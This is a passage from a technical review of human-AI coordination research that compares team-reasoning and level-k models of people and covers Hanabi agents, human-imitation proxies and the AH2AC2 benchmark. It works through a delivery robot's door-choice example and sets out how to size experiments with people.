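These results do not describe strangers who have to work out what a partner means. The hanab.live community publishes and teaches a written system of conventions that includes the finesse. Even pairs with one game together and at most two games each in the data had a gap of 22.1 points, compared with 1.2 for level-1 agents from separate training runs. The people had probably learned the same rules before they met, whereas a customer has not studied any rules for meeting a delivery robot.

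Fukushima and Puphal confirmed the pattern in a second collection of games from the same community. Their result shows that the measurements are reliable for these players, but it doesn't show that other people play the same way.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari studied a different group, 228 people who played with hand-written agents that did not follow the community's system. Two agents, Full and Intentional, chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without taking into account how the person would respond. People took similar literal risks with all three, but their gap was 24.1 points with Full, 20.2 with Intentional and 6.2 with Outer. The difference held when the researchers compared how the same people played with different agents. Two participants made 53 per cent of the plays, but leaving them out hardly changed the results.

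People can thus benefit from a machine's choice of hint without a shared rulebook, provided that the machine chooses hints with their next move in mind. But when these people played a card that no hint had touched, they failed 84 per cent of the time, compared with a 72 per cent chance of failure based on the hints' literal information alone. A customer may therefore understand a plain signal from a robot, such as stopping at a door and opening its parcel hatch, but the robot shouldn't rely on subtler ones.

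### What imitation models miss

A designer could instead train a model to imitate people, as Clone Bot's makers did, and hope that it picks up their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained one such model on 1,700 human games and, for comparison, others on games between level-5 agents. Two copies of the model trained on human games scored zero in every game together, so the researchers measured its conventions in games with a level-5 agent.

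The imitator learned the common convention well. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly above the 56.8 of level-5 agents in the same situation. But the human advantage in less common situations disappeared, as the imitator had learned that people sometimes make such plays but not when they make them. After a colour hint about another card, its gap was −5.7 points, against 61.3 for people. When it played its newest card and no hint had touched that card, its gap was −32.0, against 48.8 for people.

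Fukushima and Puphal attribute the loss to how rarely these situations occur in the training games. The models of level-5 play support this, since they imitated it more closely as the number of games rose from 1,858 to 20,000. The partner may also contribute, because a level-5 agent doesn't give finesse hints, and a person who read one into its play could fail too. With the same partner, a level-5 imitator did much better than the human imitator on unhinted cards, so the partner can't explain the whole loss there. That comparison doesn't settle whether the partner explains the loss on hints about another card. These imitators were also much smaller than the models that researchers use as human proxies, which learn from far more games. Still, a good score with an imitation model may mostly reflect the conventions that people use all the time.

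### Trained levels and human levels

An agent's trained level and a person's level in a one-shot game are built in a similar way, which is why the word "level" seems to fit both. Both start from a player whose choices convey no information, and each higher level takes the one below it as given.

A person who reasons two steps in a guessing game does so on the spot, about a task they may never have seen. A trained agent goes through its steps over a huge number of practice games, then acts without repeating them. In off-belief learning, a level also describes only how the agent interprets past actions. Even a level-1 agent expects its partner to be as capable as itself from then on, whereas a level-1 person expects a naive partner.

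This separation of past and future helps little in the parcel handover, where neither side sees the other act before choosing. Hu and colleagues note that the guarantee of a single answer fails when players move simultaneously, since in a one-step game their method is the same as self-play. They fix this by putting the moves in order without showing the first choice to the second player. If the customer chooses first in the three-door building, the robot treats that unseen choice as random and goes to a side door, as a level-1 player does. The customer in this model expects the robot to do so and also goes to a side door. With a random base policy, off-belief learning therefore gives the same prediction as level-k and never chooses the back door that team reasoning recommends.

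The training levels also don't match human steps of reasoning. Fukushima and Puphal tried to describe the human Hanabi players as a Poisson mixture of the five trained levels and estimated the average number of steps. The estimate reached 8, the highest value they allowed, because no mixture could reproduce the human gaps that were larger than those of every level. They conclude that the trained levels are not literally the levels of a cognitive hierarchy. A designer also shouldn't choose a training level based on the estimates of about 1.5 steps from one-shot games, because agents' scores with Clone Bot kept rising up to the highest level in the table, even though people seldom reason that many steps ahead.

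## Choosing an action when unsure which account fits the partner

Each training method described so far assumes one account of how a partner will behave. A robot can instead consider both accounts and go to the door that does best on average. It needs to know only how likely the customer is to be at each door, whatever their reasoning.

### Weighing the two accounts

In the three-door building, suppose a share t of customers team-reason and go to the back door, while the rest reason by levels and split evenly between the side doors. On average, a robot earns 9t at the back door and 5(1 − t) at either side door. The back door is better when t is above 5/14, or about 0.36, which is the same threshold as for the levers with payoffs of 1, 1 and 0.9.

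The table shows the robot's average payoff at each door for different values of t, with a less valuable back door and with a third side door.

| Share going to the back door (t) | Back door worth 9 | Back door worth 6 | One of two side doors | One of three side doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
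| 80% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If the back door is worth 6, the robot should switch to it when t passes 45 per cent. If the back door is worth 9 and there are three side doors, the robot should switch when t passes 27 per cent.

The threshold in the original building is below one half because wrongly assuming level-k loses more than wrongly assuming team reasoning. A robot that assumes level-k with a team-reasoning customer gets nothing instead of 9, while a robot that assumes team reasoning with a level-k customer gets nothing instead of an average of 5. Over many customers, a fixed assumption is sometimes right, so the average loss is smaller. When t is 10 per cent, a robot that always goes to the back door loses 3.6 per handover on average compared with the better choice. When t is 80 per cent, a robot that always goes to a side door loses 6.2.

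Payoff features and the customer's background set the starting value of t. That value was below the threshold among the students in both Trento and Beijing.

The designer has to estimate t from where people go, because the share of people inclined to team-reason can be much higher than t. By the earlier calculation, Bacharach's team reasoners don't choose the back door if they make up less than 5/7 of the population. If 60 per cent of customers are team reasoners and know that share, they all go to the side doors, and the robot should go there too.

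A missed handover may also cause a loss wherever it happens, such as a second trip. If that loss is c, the threshold becomes (5 + c/2)/(14 + 1.5c). Raising c from 0 to 10 lowers the threshold only from 0.36 to 0.34, and it never falls below one third, so the designer doesn't need a precise estimate of c to choose a door.

Uncertainty about t doesn't complicate a single handover either, because the robot's average payoff depends only on the average value of t. If the designer thinks t is equally likely to be 10 or 70 per cent, the average is 40 per cent, and the robot should go to the back door, where it earns 3.6 on average. A robot that knew the true share would earn 4.5 in one case and 6.3 in the other, or 5.4 on average. Finding out where people go would be worth the difference, 1.8 per handover.

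### Limiting the worst loss

A designer with no idea of t can instead choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. A robot that always goes to the back door loses at most 5 on average, and one that always goes to a side door loses at most 9, so the back door is the more cautious fixed choice.

The robot can reduce its worst average loss further by choosing at random. If it goes to the back door with probability b, it loses 9(1 − b) on average with a team reasoner and 5b with a level-k customer. The two losses are equal when b is 9/14, or about 0.64, and the robot then loses about 3.2 on average with either customer.

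Another rule that seems just as cautious maximises the lowest average payoff instead of limiting the loss, which means setting 9b equal to 5(1 − b). The robot then goes to the back door only 36 per cent of the time and earns an average of 3.2 with either type of customer. This rule favours the side doors because the robot earns less with level-k customers, whereas the rule that limits losses favours the back door because the robot can earn more there. The choice between the rules depends on whether the designer cares more about avoiding a low payoff or a missed opportunity.

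Random choice also makes a robot harder to predict, and in the experiment by Dvorak and others, people lost more when they found an AI's decisions hard to predict. A designer who can put bounds on t doesn't need to choose at random. Of the fixed choices, the back door has the smaller worst-case loss if the midpoint of the range is above 36 per cent. If t lies between 20 and 60 per cent, for example, the back door loses at most 2.2 and a side door at most 3.4.

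### Learning from repeated handovers

A robot that meets the same customer again can learn how that customer reasons. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type after the robot has seen a choice:

P(type | choice) = P(choice | type) × P(type) / P(choice),

where P(choice) is the sum of P(choice | type) × P(type) over all the types.

Suppose the robot meets a customer in three buildings with the same payoffs but different side doors, so that using a side door in one sets no precedent for the next. After each handover, the robot learns where the customer went. To allow for mistakes, assume a team reasoner goes to the back door 80 per cent of the time and to each side door 10 per cent, while a level-k customer goes to the back door 10 per cent of the time and to each side door 45 per cent. The robot starts with a 30 per cent belief that the customer is a team reasoner.

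| Handover | Belief in team reasoning | Average payoff, back door | Average payoff, side door | Robot goes to | Customer goes to | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.79 | 3.45 | Side | Back | 77% |
| 2 | 77% | 5.78 | 1.79 | Back | Side | 43% |
| 3 | 43% | 3.62 | 2.99 | Back | Back | 86% |

In the first row, the updated belief is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.77. In the second handover, the customer goes to a side door, which lowers the belief a good deal but not below 37 per cent, the point at which the robot should switch given these rates of mistakes. If the robot had assumed that people never make mistakes, the first choice would have made it certain, and the second would have been impossible under its model.

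The robot learns about its partner's type only from games in which the types behave differently. In the building where the north door is worth 10 and the south door 6, both types go north, so any number of successful handovers there would leave the belief at 30 per cent.

The rate of mistakes also matters, and it depends on how much payoff a mistake loses. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its expected payoff and β measures how reliably people choose the best option. A level-1 customer expects 3.33 from a side door and 3 from the back door, so going to the back door by mistake seems to lose very little. With β at 4, 12 per cent of level-1 customers would do so, which is close to the rate assumed above, but with β at 1, 26 per cent would. At that higher rate, if team reasoners still went to the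 back door 80 per cent of the time, the customer's first trip there would raise the belief in team reasoning only to about 57 per cent.

People also change. If a customer goes to the back door ten times in a row, the robot becomes so sure that it would need to see 14 trips to a side door before changing its choice. The designer can prevent this by making old evidence fade, for example by multiplying the log odds by 0.7 before each update. Three trips to a side door would then be enough.

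Even if it gives older evidence less weight, this method assumes that a customer has a type the robot can learn. Most students in Trento chose like team reasoners in some games and like level-k reasoners in others, so what a robot learns in one building may not apply in a building with different payoffs.

### Customers who fit neither type

Bayes' rule divides belief only among the types on the designer's list, so the robot can become nearly certain of a wrong type. Suppose a customer always goes to the left side door of the same building because it is closest to the bus stop. After three handovers, the robot above is more than 99 per cent sure that the customer is level-k. It then picks a side door at random and misses the customer half the time, although it could have found the right door by counting the customer's past choices.

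Adding a third type, a creature of habit, can correct this. If this type repeats its last choice 80 per cent of the time and has a starting probability of only 10 per cent, it would take five trips to the left door for the robot to consider habit the most likely explanation. But the robot would go to the left door from the second handover on, because its other two types don't favour either side door and a small probability of habit is enough to break the tie. The extra type does no harm here if the customer is a level-k reasoner.

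The customer might also be a virtual bargainer, who sometimes makes the same choice as a level-1 customer. In the earlier example with the depot, both go to the door on the right. Without the depot, the level-1 customer still goes right, but the virtual bargainer goes left. A team reasoner who adds up the payoffs goes left either way, so a robot would have to see the customer's choice both with and without the depot to tell the three apart. When predicting what a virtual bargainer would do, the robot should also leave out anything the customer doesn't know, since, according to *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, people base the imagined bargain only on their common ground.

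Finally, the customer may be learning too. *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* describes players who cannot communicate and start with incompatible focal points. Over repeated rounds, they move towards focal points, stay when they reach one, and switch to another if the other player is close to theirs. A customer who behaves like this has no fixed pattern for the robot to find, so the robot may do better to stay at one door until the customer comes there.

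### Systems that infer how a partner plans

Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, put both accounts into one model. Its cooperative mode imagines a "group-agent" that controls both players and maximises

U_G = w U₁ + (1 − w) U₂,

where w is the weight on the first player's payoff. Each player then does their own part in the resulting plan. In the competitive mode, a level-k player responds to a level-0 player who heads for their own goal as if nobody else were there. The model uses Bayes' rule to work out from the other player's moves which mode they are in, and can then cooperate with those who cooperate.

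Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with people by having pairs recruited online move pieces around a small grid for 30 rounds. Players earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each move. About 50 pairs played each of four games, two coordination games and two social dilemmas, in which each player could gain at the other's expense. The model predicted each round from the pair's earlier rounds. Its predictions of how often both players in a pair would reach their goals correlated with what the pairs did at 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. The correlations for versions with only one mode were 0.60 to 0.91 in the coordination games and at most 0.45 in the dilemmas. These results show that two modes describe pairs of people better than one, but the model did not play with anyone, so it is still unknown whether an agent with two modes would do better with people.

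In the three-door building, this model's cooperative mode would almost never go to the back door. An agent that controls both players values "both left" and "both right" at 10 and "both back" at 9, so it prefers the side doors. When each player works out their own part, the two side-door plans are equally good, so the player picks left or right at random. With β at 4, the value Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used, the player goes to the back door less than 1 per cent of the time. The competitive mode also leads to a side door, so the model could not learn anything about the customer here. To reproduce team reasoning, a designer would have to add the step that rules out plans strangers can't follow.

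Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use learning to break such ties. After two players succeed by both going clockwise, the model makes clockwise more likely in the next round. When one player has to take the long way round, the model infers w from who did so before and predicts that the same player will do it again. They note that players who insist on the advantage will gain a larger share over time. A robot that learned this way could end up always sending an obliging customer to the far door, so a designer may prefer to keep w fixed.

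Shum and colleagues extended this approach to three or more players by combining joint planning and best response. Their model can represent, for instance, an agent that best-responds to two others who are planning together. People watched short scenes in which three hunters chased stags, which take at least two hunters to catch, and hares, which take one. The model's inferences about who was cooperating with whom closely matched people's. The model has the same difficulty with the three-door building, because its joint planners also break ties at random.

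In the "Imagined We" model, each agent is unsure which goal the group is pursuing. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested the model in a game where hunters have to corner moving prey together. Each simulated hunter imagines a single agent that controls all the hunters like parts of its body, infers from their movements which prey this agent is after, and does its own part. The paper compared these hunters with people and with hunters trained by reinforcement learning on a shared reward. Unlike the reward-trained hunters, people and the "Imagined We" hunters kept catching prey when there were more prey or the prey moved faster, because they committed to the same animal.

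Tang and colleagues found that mixed teams of people and machines performed about as well as all-human teams when the machines were "Imagined We" hunters, while each additional reward-sharing hunter reduced the team's performance. In one recorded game, a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing a different animal from the two people on its team. One of the people eventually gave up on the other's target, and all three hunters ended up chasing different animals.

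This is a promising way for a robot that can see its customer approaching to choose between two equally good side doors, since a few steps to the left show where the pair might meet. But the model assumes that everyone is pursuing a joint goal, so a robot using it would interpret a customer's habits as part of a plan. In the simulations from *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, agents still converged when they had only an approximate model of each other. A customer who is not trying to plan jointly may be a harder case.

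Other agents learn their list of types from data. In *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) used a program to group recorded pairs of people playing the cooking game Overcooked by the order in which they did the tasks and how they divided them. They then trained one policy for each group. In a new game, the agent gives more weight to the policies that best predict the person's moves, especially the most recent ones, and takes the action with the highest weighted vote.

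It weights strategies more cautiously than Bayes' rule does. With K strategies, each weight is (1 − d)/(K − 1), where d is the strategy's share of the total prediction error. Even a strategy that predicts perfectly gets a weight of 1/(K − 1), which is one half with three strategies, so the agent never fully commits to it, however long it watches.

In a test with 125 people and five kitchens, teams with the strategy-matching agent served significantly more orders in two kitchens than teams with an agent trained on a single model of human play. The difference was not significant in the other three. People preferred the strategy-matching agent in one kitchen and the other agent in another. Zhao and colleagues also found in simulations that two players with the same strategy sometimes did worse than two with different ones. An agent that has identified its partner's strategy therefore still has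 to work out the best response to it.

### Using a partner's social preferences

An agent can also learn about its partner before the game begins. Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, studied this in the bargaining table game, where players who disagree about a disc each lose a fifth of its value. They used six choices about dividing resources to measure each student's social value orientation, an angle that shows how much the student cares about another person's payoff. A model trained on 38 students used this angle and features of the board to predict whether a player would give every disc to the nearest player.

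The angle seemed to help a great deal, raising the model's accuracy from 68 to 85 per cent. Without it, the model was barely better than a rule that always predicts "no", which would have been right 66 per cent of the time. But Mizrahi and colleagues split the data at random by individual choice, so the model could have been trained on some of a student's choices and tested on others. Since few students have exactly the same angle, part of the gain may come from identifying individual students by their angle.

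The agent follows the nearest-player rule with the probability the model predicts for its partner, and otherwise claims every disc. It earned more on average than the students did when tested against the recorded choices of 93 other students. Mizrahi and colleagues report that it also beat agents that always followed one policy.

An agent with such a prediction should always choose the policy with the higher average payoff on that board, rather than match the partner's probability. Matching earns an average between the payoffs of the two policies, so it can't earn more than the better one. In the three-door building with t at 80 per cent, a robot that always went to the back door would earn 7.2, and one that went there 80 per cent of the time would earn 6.0.

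In this game, the cautious nearest-player rule gave a lower average payoff than claiming everything, but a higher minimum. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should claim a disc if the probability that the partner leaves it to the agent is above p/(1 + 2p), where p is the share of the disc's value lost in a disagreement. This threshold rises from one in seven when p is 0.2 to about one in three when p is 0.9, so claiming everything would be much riskier at the higher penalty.

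The students don't divide neatly into two types. If each had either followed the nearest-player rule or claimed everything, the agent that claimed everything could never have earned more than one that followed the rule. It did earn more, so some students must have done something else, such as leaving the agent discs nearer to themselves.

Language models have not yet clearly improved on these agents. Aharon and colleagues gave their models a single description of the bargaining game, so the models had no earlier choices from which to infer how a partner reasons. Instructions on how to behave had little effect on the larger of their two models, which earned 27.3 when told to be greedy and 29.1 when told to cooperate. The student in the other role earned 31.5 and 32.9. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) presents a Bayesian agent that infers from chat messages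 what each member of a team believes. In simulations based on 29 human teams solving a puzzle, its interventions raised the share of correct answers from 77 to 82 per cent. The agent does not infer how many steps ahead people reason.

### Moving first, signalling or asking

A robot that can communicate often doesn't need to guess. If it asks the customer which door to use and gets a reliable answer, it can earn 10. Without asking, it earns the larger of 9t and 5(1 − t), so asking is worth 10 minus that amount. This value is 5 when nobody team-reasons and 1 when everybody does, and it peaks at 6.8 when t is at the threshold of 0.36, where both options earn the same. The robot should ask whenever a message would reduce the pair's combined payoff by less than the value of asking.

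If the customer can't answer but can see the robot, the robot can go to a side door and wait. Any customer who notices it there does best by joining it, whether they reason as a team or by levels. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes an experiment in which pairs of chimpanzees could leave a small reward for a larger one that they could only get together. Usually one set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded much less often.

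The robot should also allow for the chance that the customer won't see it. Let v be the probability that the customer sees it. A side door then gives 10v + 5(1 − v)(1 − t) on average, and the back door gives 9v + 9(1 − v)t. If 60 per cent of customers would go to the back door unprompted (t = 0.6), the side door is better only when v is above 0.77. Below that, the robot should wait at the back door, even though any customer who saw it would have followed it to a better door.

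A signal such as a flashing light adds the further risk that the customer won't realise it is a signal. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that a demonstration works only if the observer understands that it is meant to convey something. Context can help, and Stacy, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *Intuitive Signaling Through an “Imagined We”* that even young children use it to interpret ambiguous signals. However, people in Westby and Riedl's puzzle gave too little weight to useful but ambiguous messages, so a robot with a screen should display "Meet me at the left door" instead of relying on a light.

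When the customer could gain by breaking an agreement, the robot's behavior matters as well as what it says. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports experiments in which language-model agents that could talk to people and acted fairly, though not perfectly, drew about as much cooperation as people do from one another. This held whether or not people knew they were dealing with a machine.

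## Testing the choice of model with people

A robot can fail to meet a customer for reasons unrelated to its model of human reasoning. The customer may misread the instructions, take a wrong turn or always use the same door. To test whether team reasoning or level-k is the better assumption, a designer therefore needs tasks where the choice matters, suitable partners, and enough meetings to tell a real difference from luck.

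### Choosing tasks on which the accounts disagree

The designer should first check that the two assumptions would make the robot act differently. In a Hi-Lo game they don't, because the robot chooses the better option under both, but the game is still useful as a control. If many people choose the lower option, they have probably misunderstood the task or don't trust the robot to act sensibly, and their choices in harder buildings will be difficult to interpret.

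The tasks should also include some that favour each account. In the nine Trento games on which the accounts disagree, a robot that always chose the third option would have matched 35 per cent of students on average. A robot that picked one of the paired options at random would have matched 32 per cent, assuming that the students who avoided the third option split evenly between the other two. These averages are close, but the first robot would have led by 83 percentage points in one game and trailed by 48 in another. A robot that made the better choice in every game would have matched 55 per cent, though it could have known which choice was better only from the results. Designers should therefore report results for each kind of game separately.

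Finally, the test must use a task in which players can't do well by ignoring each other. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, programmed two pairs of agents for a kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked. The pair that passed ingredients to each other scored 408, and the pair that worked separately scored 306. An agent trained with a varied population of partners did about as well as the separate workers, and people who played with it couldn't get far above that score. An agent like this can look like a decent partner without coordinating, which isn't possible in a parcel handover.

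### What each kind of partner can show

The easiest partner to test an agent with is a copy of itself. In the three-door building, a team-reasoning robot earns 9 with its copy, and a level-k robot that picks a side door at random earns 5. A robot that always goes left earns 10 with its copy, even though it has no model of the customer.

| Partner | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
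| Copies of the agent | The agent can carry out its own plan | Whether anybody else would follow the plan |
| Separately trained agents | The plan doesn't depend on accidents of one training run | Whether people reason as these agents do |
| Human proxies | The agent fits habits found in recorded play | How people react to this agent, and what people outside the recordings do |
| Real people | The assumption works for these people in these tasks | Whether it works for other people and other tasks |

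Human proxies are models trained to imitate people. Testing agents with them grew out of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), in which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified Overcooked where two players cook and deliver onion soup. For each of five kitchens, they recorded 12 to 17 usable games between people, split the recordings into two halves and trained an imitation model on each. One model served as a training partner and the other as the test proxy, so no agent was tested with the model it had trained with.

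Agents trained by self-play, or with a population of other agents, did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the proxy. An agent trained with the first imitation model did far better with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one of the three agents. The agent trained on human data did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than with the proxy.

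They suspect the gap shrank because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agent kept to a particular route even when somebody stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The proxy could not learn this, so tests with it overstated the harm done by the agent's rigidity. This overstatement is smaller for a single handover, where the customer has no time to adapt.

Proxies can also make an agent look better than it is. Paleja and colleagues took one of the publicly available agents from Carroll's project and tried passing it onions over the counter. The agent froze for about 80 per cent of the remaining time, and the pair scored nothing. When the person adopted the agent's strategy instead, the pair scored 40. This was a demonstration, not an experiment, but it shows how an agent can fail when its partner uses a strategy that was probably rare in the recordings it learned from.

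### The AH2AC2 benchmark

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created a shared test for Hanabi, AH2AC2, in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained four proxies for human players on games from hanab.live, two on 101,096 two-player games and two on 46,525 three-player games.

In training, a model first learned to predict people's moves, then improved by playing with copies of itself, with a penalty for drifting from its imitation of people. The second stage matters because models trained only to imitate make mistakes in situations they have not seen. In two-player games with their own copies, these imitators scored zero 11 to 18 per cent of the time, while the final proxies did so 0.1 per cent of the time or less. The proxies were slightly less accurate than the imitators at predicting people's moves. In games held back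 from training, the two-player proxies each predicted 63 per cent of moves, 3 and 8 percentage points fewer than the imitators they started from.

Anyone who wants to test an agent must register the experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The organisers keep the proxies on their own server and have released only 3,079 of the human games, to stop entrants from training on the test. The table shows the average scores, out of 25, that Dizdarević and colleagues published with the benchmark.

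| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitation model | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play close to human play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
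| DeepSeek-R1, plain instructions | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Proxies with copies of themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The best two-player agent used no human data, which suggests that the methods tested here make poor use of a few thousand games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games in each setting, so its scores are less certain. Newer reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a separate study whose scores are not comparable with these.

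The averages also don't show how the agents fail. Other-Play's median score in two-player games was 19, well above its mean, because it played many good games and some very bad ones. DeepSeek-R1's median was zero, so it lost at least half of its two-player games outright.

A high score on AH2AC2 shows that an agent coordinates well with players who have studied the hanab.live conventions, but not necessarily with strangers. The released games averaged about 23.4 points, whereas the 425 games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed averaged 18.5, so the proxies probably imitate successful play more than typical play. Imitation can also lose rare conventions, as Fukushima and Puphal found with their own smaller models. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that their proxies hint about as often as people do, but they didn't have the proxies play with people, which they describe as the ultimate validation.

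An agent's score can vary widely with its partner. Other-Play agents averaged 8.55 points with Clone Bot, 13.91 with the AH2AC2 proxies and 15.75 with the board game club, though these scores did not all come from the same agent. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study of whether agents rank the same with people as they do in cross-play.

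### Scores and people's preferences

People may dislike an agent that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Nobody knew which agent they were playing with. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and understood it better.

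Experienced players were the most negative about the Other-Play agent. Three people reached 24 points in a game with it, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although two of them had scored about twice as many total points with Other-Play as with SmartBot. One player complained about how the agent responded to a hint about a card: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

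*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested eight agents with 241 people. It added up people's answers to six questions about teamwork to get a rating, then compared the ratings with the scores. When an agent that moved at random was left out, the correlation between rating and score was only 0.20. An agent's average score with a pool of other agents did not significantly predict its rating (0.05), but this is weak evidence because the comparison included only seven agents. Off-belief agents were among the best liked, and Other-Play was again rated poorly.

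People seem to react strongly to moves that look foolish. Players could press a button when a move seemed questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses that followed a played card came after the agent had played a card it already knew would not fit. A delivery robot runs a similar risk if it chooses the back door, which is worth less to both sides. A customer who has not noticed that the side doors are interchangeable may see that choice as a mistake, even when the robot's reasoning is sound. A designer should therefore ask customers whether they would use the robot again, as well as counting the handovers.

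### How many people a test needs

Suppose that one robot meets a share p₁ of its customers and another meets a share p₂. A common standard is a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of people needed for each robot is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

In the Trento game with options (10, 9), (9, 10) and (8, 8), a robot that chooses (8, 8) would match 43.7 per cent of students, and a robot that chooses one of the others would match about 28.2 per cent. The bracket in the formula is 0.246 + 0.202 = 0.448 and the squared difference is 0.0242, so the test needs about 146 people per robot, or 292 in all. The table applies the formula to other pairs of rates.

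| Match rates | People per robot |
|---|---|
| 43% and 14%, as with two 10s and a 9 in Trento | 33 |
| 44% and 28% | 146 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,562 |

With 20 people per robot, roughly the number per agent in Carroll and colleagues' study, a test of single handovers would reliably detect only differences in success rates of about 40 percentage points or more. Overcooked gives more information per person because each game produces a running score instead of a single success or failure.

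A designer can recruit fewer people by scoring each person's choice against both robots. This works in a one-shot handover because the customer chooses before seeing where the robot went, provided that customers hear the same description of each robot. One robot picks at random between the two paired options, so it matches half the time when the customer picks one of them. The other picks the third option, so it does better if more than a third of people choose that option. About 180 people in total are enough to test whether they do. This doesn't work in Overcooked or Hanabi, where people respond to what their partner does.

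Testing several handovers per person also helps, but an extra handover with the same person adds less information than one with a new person, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between two results from the same person is 0.2, ten handovers with that person give as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent ones.

The main measure should be the average payoff, because match rates can mislead when the doors have different values. If 35 per cent of customers go to the back door, worth 9, and 32.5 per cent go to a side door worth 10, a robot at the back door meets more people but earns less on average (3.15 against 3.25).

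When people play with more than one agent, half of them should start with each, because scores in the 2021 Hanabi study were higher in the second set of games. The 40-person study in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) balanced the order this way and hid which agent was which. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), each of 73 participants met an agent drawn at random from eight training runs of each method, so one lucky run could not decide the result.

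### Signs that the robot assumed the wrong account

Misses are most informative when the designer also records where the person went.

| Where the misses are concentrated | Where people went instead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A level-k robot, in games with a unique option that pays less | The unique option | People are team reasoning |
| A team-reasoning robot, in games with unequal payoffs | The option that is better for them, or the one that is better for the robot | People are responding to a guess about the robot, as in level-k |
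| A team-reasoning robot, in games with a unique option that pays less | The higher-paying options, evenly split | People use level-k, haven't noticed the problem or doubt the robot |
| Either robot, in games with equal payoffs and different labels | One option that the robot did not expect | The account may be right and the designer's view of what stands out wrong |
| Either robot, in Hi-Lo games | The lower option | People misunderstand the task or distrust the robot |

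The third row is ambiguous, since a team reasoner who doubts that the robot will do its part also goes to a side door. The designer can test for this doubt by telling some customers that the robot works out what is best for both sides and does its part. If more of them go to the back door, doubt was at least part of the cause. If nothing changes, level-k reasoning or a failure to notice the problem becomes more likely.

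### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have compared an agent that assumes team reasoning with one that assumes level-k by pairing each with strangers on the same tasks. Among the closest studies, the model by Kleiman-Weiner and others, which has cooperative and competitive modes, predicted people's moves but never played with them. Aharon and colleagues compared language models with answers that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had given years earlier. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also relies on human data from earlier studies. Siu and colleagues paired live players with Other-Play, which resembles team reasoning when labels are useless, and with off-belief agents, which are trained in levels. But they used the game Hanabi, which was not designed to separate the two accounts, and the methods differ in other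 ways too.

The Trento choices show how the two robots would fare if customers treated them as fellow students. We lack evidence that people choose the same way when they know their partner is a machine. An online experiment could tell one group that their partner is another participant, a second group that it is a program, and a third that it is a program that looks for the best plan for both players and does its part. The third description has to be true, so that group would be paid according to the team-reasoning agent's choices.

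Everybody would play the same twelve games once, without feedback, and receive the payoff from one game drawn at random. Two games would be Hi-Lo controls. In four, only one option would pay both players equally. In another four, one option would be unique but pay both players less than the others. The last two would depend on the options' labels, which a separate group would rate beforehand. The designers would register the level-0 rule, the group payoff and both agents' choices before anybody played.

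Suppose that 43.7 per cent of people choose the third option with a human partner, as in Trento, but only 30 per cent do so with a machine. That drop would make the paired options the better choice for the robot. Detecting it would take about 190 people per group, or about 270 if the designers test four games separately and correct for multiple comparisons.

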